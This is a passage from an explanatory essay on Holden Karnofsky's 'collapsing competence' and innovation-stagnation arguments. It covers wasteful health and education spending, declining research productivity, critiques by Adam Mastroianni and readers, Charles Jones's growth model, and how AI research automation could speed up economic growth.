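Judging by national figures, land explains little of the rise in housing costs. Helland and Tabarrok put the increase in residential construction costs since 1950 at about 40%, not far below Alexander's figure of 50% for housing. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and homes have also become larger. Land scarcity probably matters most in expensive cities, and a national average would mostly hide that effect.

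### Is waste a kind of decline?

Karnofsky grants that people could call it dysfunctional to pay more and more for quality that may be illusory. He doesn't count it as decline, because buyers may always have been this bad at judging schools and hospitals. But a society that wastes a tenth of its income in one generation and a fifth in the next is losing more, even if its judgement hasn't worsened. The collapsing competence hypothesis is about results relative to resources, so growing waste counts as a decline in performance.

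It is very uncertain how much of the spending is wasted. David Cutler, a health adviser to President Obama, thought the United States could cut a third of its health spending without harming patients. Rates of spinal surgery vary sixfold across the country, and differences between patients explain only a tenth of that variation. But Helland and Tabarrok calculate that America's extra health spending, about $3,000 per person each year compared with other rich countries, would be worth the money if each year of spending added five and a half days of life. Flat test scores may also miss some benefits of education spending, since one study they cite found that pupils from smaller classes earned more as adults.

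Such waste is different from losing a skill. A Seattle hospital system standardised its back pain treatment around scientifically supported methods, which cut the cost per case by 55% and left patients more satisfied. One person told Alexander about running a private school that did as well as public schools for $3,000 a pupil, a quarter of the usual cost. The school example is an anecdote, and neither example shows how common such savings could be. But the Seattle case is hard to reconcile with the idea that hospitals have forgotten how to provide good care cheaply.

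## Why innovation slows, and what that implies for growth and AI

The collapsing civilizational competence hypothesis covers the rising cost of things people already know how to provide, such as schools and hospitals. It also covers innovation stagnation, the complaint that people produce fewer new things, such as symphonies, theories and inventions, relative to the number of people able to innovate. That comparison is essential because the amount of innovation hasn't fallen in most of Karnofsky's data.

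### Acclaimed figures since 1400

The first charts in *Where's Today's Beethoven?* use data from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, which ranks about 4,000 artists, thinkers and scientists by how much space reference works give them. The charts cover those from Europe and the United States between 1400 and 1950. Murray treats the ranking as a measure of excellence, but Karnofsky takes it only as a measure of critics' acclaim, including their Western bias.

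The total rose in both science and the arts. Per person, acclaimed scientists also became more common, while the arts stayed roughly flat apart from a possible peak between 1450 and 1650, about 50% above the later level. A decline appears only when Karnofsky divides by the effective population, the number of people with enough health, education and access to have a realistic chance of innovating.

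Nobody has counted those people, so Karnofsky guessed how fast their number grew in each period. He explains in Cold Takes' *Supplement for "Where's today's Beethoven?"* that he collected figures on literacy, city living, extreme poverty and university degrees, and leaned towards whichever measure had changed fastest. Output per person was nearly constant, so almost any adjustment for better schooling and health will produce a decline, but how steep it looks depends on his guesses.

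Ben Todd, one of Karnofsky's readers, suggested that perhaps one person in ten million is a top innovator, regardless of how many others can read. If so, innovation should be measured relative to total population, and most of the decline would disappear. Karnofsky found this hard to believe, because innovation was so concentrated in a few places for much of history that exposure to other innovators must matter. The truth is probably in between. Beethoven came from a family of court musicians and would have had lessons whatever the literacy rate, so the number of potential Beethovens has probably grown more slowly than the number of people who can read.

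For the years after 1950, Karnofsky used critics' lists of the best films, albums, television shows and video games. The amount of acclaimed work relative to effective population generally peaks soon after an art form takes off and then declines. Film has a second peak around the time colour became standard. He calls the population estimates behind these charts "especially suspect".

### Research productivity

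The economic evidence is firmer because it doesn't depend on critics' judgments. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures innovation by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly skilled workers.

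American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity, or growth per researcher, has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Growth itself fell by less than half, so most of the fall in productivity comes from needing far more researchers to achieve similar growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip also now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

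Much of the dispute about Bloom and colleagues' paper concerns their decision to count a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. The OECD gives the example of American corn, whose yield rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008 while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. An extra 1.5 bushels is a 1.5% gain on a yield of 100 but only a 1% gain on a yield of 150, so the percentage gains shrank even though researchers were adding as many bushels as before.

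### A golden age, bad taste or mining

Karnofsky considers three explanations for stagnation. Some earlier culture may have supported innovators better, which would make it a golden age worth copying. Critics may have bad taste and overrate the past. Or innovation may resemble mining: people find the easier ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder to find.

Karnofsky's data contain a few candidates for a golden age. The Netherlands had 5.4 acclaimed figures per million people between 1600 and 1649, about twice the British rate, and Greece had nearly 23 per million in the late fifth century BC. But 66 of the 72 acclaimed figures before 400 BC were Greek. He thinks it unlikely that the first place to take up this kind of work was also the best at it, and suspects that Aristotle and Hippocrates owe much of their standing to being early. He also doubts that Athens's appetite for new ideas,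 which its admirers might still want to copy, was large by modern standards.

He also sees no convincing account of what past cultures did better. He doubts the common suggestion that universities now stifle original thinkers, because more people than ever can afford to pursue their own curiosity and most breakthroughs still come from people with conventional credentials. Art has slowed too, though it has no close equivalent of academia that could explain the slowdown.

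The mining hypothesis explains the usual shape of Karnofsky's charts, in which a burst of acclaimed work follows the opening of a field and output per innovator then falls. A series of golden ages should look more irregular. But Karnofsky averaged the counts over neighbouring years and interpolated the effective population. Both steps make the decline smoother, which weakens this argument for mining.

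The mining analogy fits physics more obviously than music, since writing a melody doesn't use it up. In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, Karnofsky extends it to art by arguing that audiences value originality. They enjoy a work less if it closely resembles one they know, so each great work rules out some possibilities for later artists. He points out that film sequels are usually worse than the originals, even with the same people and bigger budgets, whereas software, which only has to be useful, usually improves with each new version.

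The effect should be weakest at the extremes. Devoted fans may enjoy music that builds on everything they have heard, however strange it sounds to others, and a mass audience may not mind a borrowed tune. Acclaim like Beethoven's requires work that is both original and widely accessible, and being early helps with that. Karnofsky offers this as speculation and suggests testing it by telling people different stories about which of two works came first and seeing whether their ratings change.

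### Limited room in the histories

On 25 January 2022, Karnofsky gave more weight to bad taste as an explanation, partly because of a comparison of Rolling Stone's 2004 and 2021 lists of the 500 best songs. Both lists put the peak of music several decades in the past, but the peak in the 2021 list was about seven years later, so critics may simply favour the music of their youth.

Several readers argued that critics and historians can give attention to only a few recent names. One of them, Vadim A., imagined a year long ago with 100 serious books and a recent year with 10,000. Critics can read and discuss only a small part of the recent output, and their successors mostly read what they recommended. Even if there were 100 times as many good books, the number on lists of great works would hardly change, and the number per writer would fall. This is close to what Karnofsky found for the arts.

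Karnofsky accepted this as a large part of the explanation but noticed a problem with it. If critics have any success in finding the best of 10,000 books, their few choices should be better than the best of 100 and should outrank the old favourites. Yet the most acclaimed works still tend to come from early in a field. His objection depends on critics noticing the best new books and being willing to rank them above Shakespeare.

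After these exchanges, he thought that people who ignored reputation might find no stagnation in art. He didn't extend this to technology, where progress can be measured without relying on reputation, for example by counting the transistors on a chip. He still believed that "we need more innovators, or growth is going to fall".

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni also rejected that view of science. In *Ideas aren’t getting harder to find* (2022), he argued that discoveries open the way to further discoveries, that new tools let scientists answer old questions, and that scientists have wrongly declared their fields finished before. In the 1890s, for example, the physicist Albert Michelson expected future discoveries to lie "in the sixth place of decimals". Mastroianni also wrote that he had pitched 59 research ideas to his supervisor in two years.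 Two became projects, and only about a quarter of the rest failed because somebody had already done them.

This is good evidence that psychology has plenty of questions left. But as Trevor Klee pointed out in a comment on Mastroianni's blog, Experimental History, ideas can remain abundant while useful ones take more effort to find. Mastroianni replied that if ideas keep getting harder to find, people will eventually stop finding them, so the two claims are similar in practice.

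He believes that progress comes from changing methods, as when people who want to go higher invent the balloon instead of building taller lifts. Michael Nielsen made a similar point to Karnofsky, citing Alan Turing, whose work in an obscure branch of logic opened up computer science. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy include new fields, and they also show research productivity falling. Karnofsky added that fundamental new fields seem to be getting rarer. By his rough count, six natural and formal sciences took their modern form by about the 1600s, and only three or four have appeared since 1800.

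Mastroianni's technical objections are more serious. He pointed out that nobody knows how fast chips would have improved with the research staff of 1971, so the 18-fold increase in researchers may not have been necessary. But that would mean competing chipmakers spent decades paying for many researchers they didn't need. He also found it suspicious that research productivity should fall in every field at once, but there were exceptions. By one measure, cotton research became more productive, and so did some cancer research until the mid-1980s. Research productivity also rose at 22% of the companies in one sample of 1,712.

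He offers crowding as another explanation. Two thousand builders can't remodel a kitchen a thousand times faster than two, and scientists may get in each other's way too. Crowding probably explains some of the decline, but it can't easily explain all of it. Even if doubling the number of researchers raised growth by only a fifth, a 23-fold increase would have more than doubled growth, but growth fell.

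The remaining possibility is that researchers or their institutions have got worse. Mastroianni blames competitive careers and peer review for discouraging risky work, but output per researcher would fall whether ideas became harder to find or institutions became worse at finding them. Another commenter, Dallas Weaver, noted that productivity figures count only the ideas that businesses manage to use, which requires money and official permission. Stakeholder management could therefore reduce measured innovation without affecting discovery. That explanation is less likely for chips, where progress is measured by a physical result and stayed fast. Mining remains the best single explanation for technology, but the evidence doesn't exclude some institutional decline.

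### Jones's model of growth

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, works with a model that turns mining into a forecast. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calls it semi-endogenous. More researchers produce more ideas, but each further advance takes more effort. Leaving out an adjustment for duplicated work, the model says:

idea growth = a × S × A^(−b)

S is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and a and b are positive constants. A higher b means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Growth can stay steady only if S rises fast enough to cancel the fall in A^(−b), so the steady growth rate of ideas equals the growth rate of researchers divided by b.

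Bloom and colleagues' 2017 paper puts b at 3.4 for the American economy, and Jones uses a value of about 3. If b is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, the stock of ideas grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, a 26% increase in the stock of ideas would halve its growth rate. Growth would fall to 0.5% after about 33 years and to 0.25% after a century, and would keep falling towards zero, even if every researcher worked as well as before.

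The value of b also determines how absolute gains change. If b is 1, a constant number of researchers produces constant absolute gains, as in the OECD's corn example. If b is 3, the absolute gains shrink too. For computer chips, b is only 0.2, but research productivity still fell quickly because chip density grew by about 35% a year.

In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, because the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%. Jones estimates that population growth supplied only about 0.3 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth in income per person since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, a larger share of people in work, better use of talent and a larger share of people in research, none of which can rise forever. In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky quotes Jones's conclusion that growth in living standards could eventually fall to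 0.3% a year. If the population shrinks, growth would stop.

The slowdown could be a long way off, because the world has a large supply of unused talent. It has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky therefore expects more from opening research to people in poor countries, from population growth and from AI than from reviving the culture of an earlier age. He calls cultural and institutional reform "smaller potatoes". He also says these models aren't settled science, and Jones describes his own breakdown of American growth as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

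### The "Most Important Century" argument

Karnofsky had already argued on other grounds that growth must slow. His "Most Important Century" series, from 2021, argues that AI could make this century the most important in human history. In one of its essays, *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would be about 3 × 10^70 times larger after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Some readers replied that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without more materials, and he answered them in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*.

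The calculation shows only that the present growth rate can't last for thousands of years. Growth could fade, as in Jones's model with a constant number of researchers, or a catastrophe could end it. AI could also speed it up enormously before it reaches its limits.

For most of history, better techniques produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. That loop broke when richer societies began having fewer children. AI that could do research would restore it, because people could spend the proceeds of new ideas on more computers to run more AI researchers. Karnofsky calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years. The belief that innovation depends on the number of minds at work can therefore imply both a slowdown by default and explosive growth caused by AI.

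The strength of the loop would depend on b. Suppose 1% more ideas led to 1% more resources, and so to 1% more AI researchers. If b is 3, steady growth needs 3% more researchers for each 1% more ideas, so growth would still fade. In a version of Jones's model that Karnofsky quotes, growth becomes explosive if the fraction of research tasks done by machines reaches b. A fraction can't exceed 1, so automating research alone wouldn't be enough if b is 3, though it could be enough in a field like chips. Explosive growth across the whole economy is easier to reach if machines also do ordinary work, because they could then build more machines even if the human population didn't grow.

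### Faster AI research and faster innovation

The loop could start with AI that speeds up research on AI itself, well before innovation speeds up everywhere else. Even in a laboratory, the tasks that still needed people would limit the gain. If AI did half of a project instantly and people took as long as before to do the other half, the project would finish at most twice as fast.

Such an acceleration could fade as the easier improvements ran out, and how long it lasted would depend on b for AI research. It would also add little to innovation across the economy at first. If AI research accounted for a twentieth of all innovation, doubling its speed would directly raise the total by only 5%. A larger effect would require people to use the better models to improve medicines, crops or buildings, and that work would still have to wait for trials, harvests and planning hearings. Bloom and colleagues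 used ten-year averages of productivity growth, so their method could take years to detect even a large acceleration.
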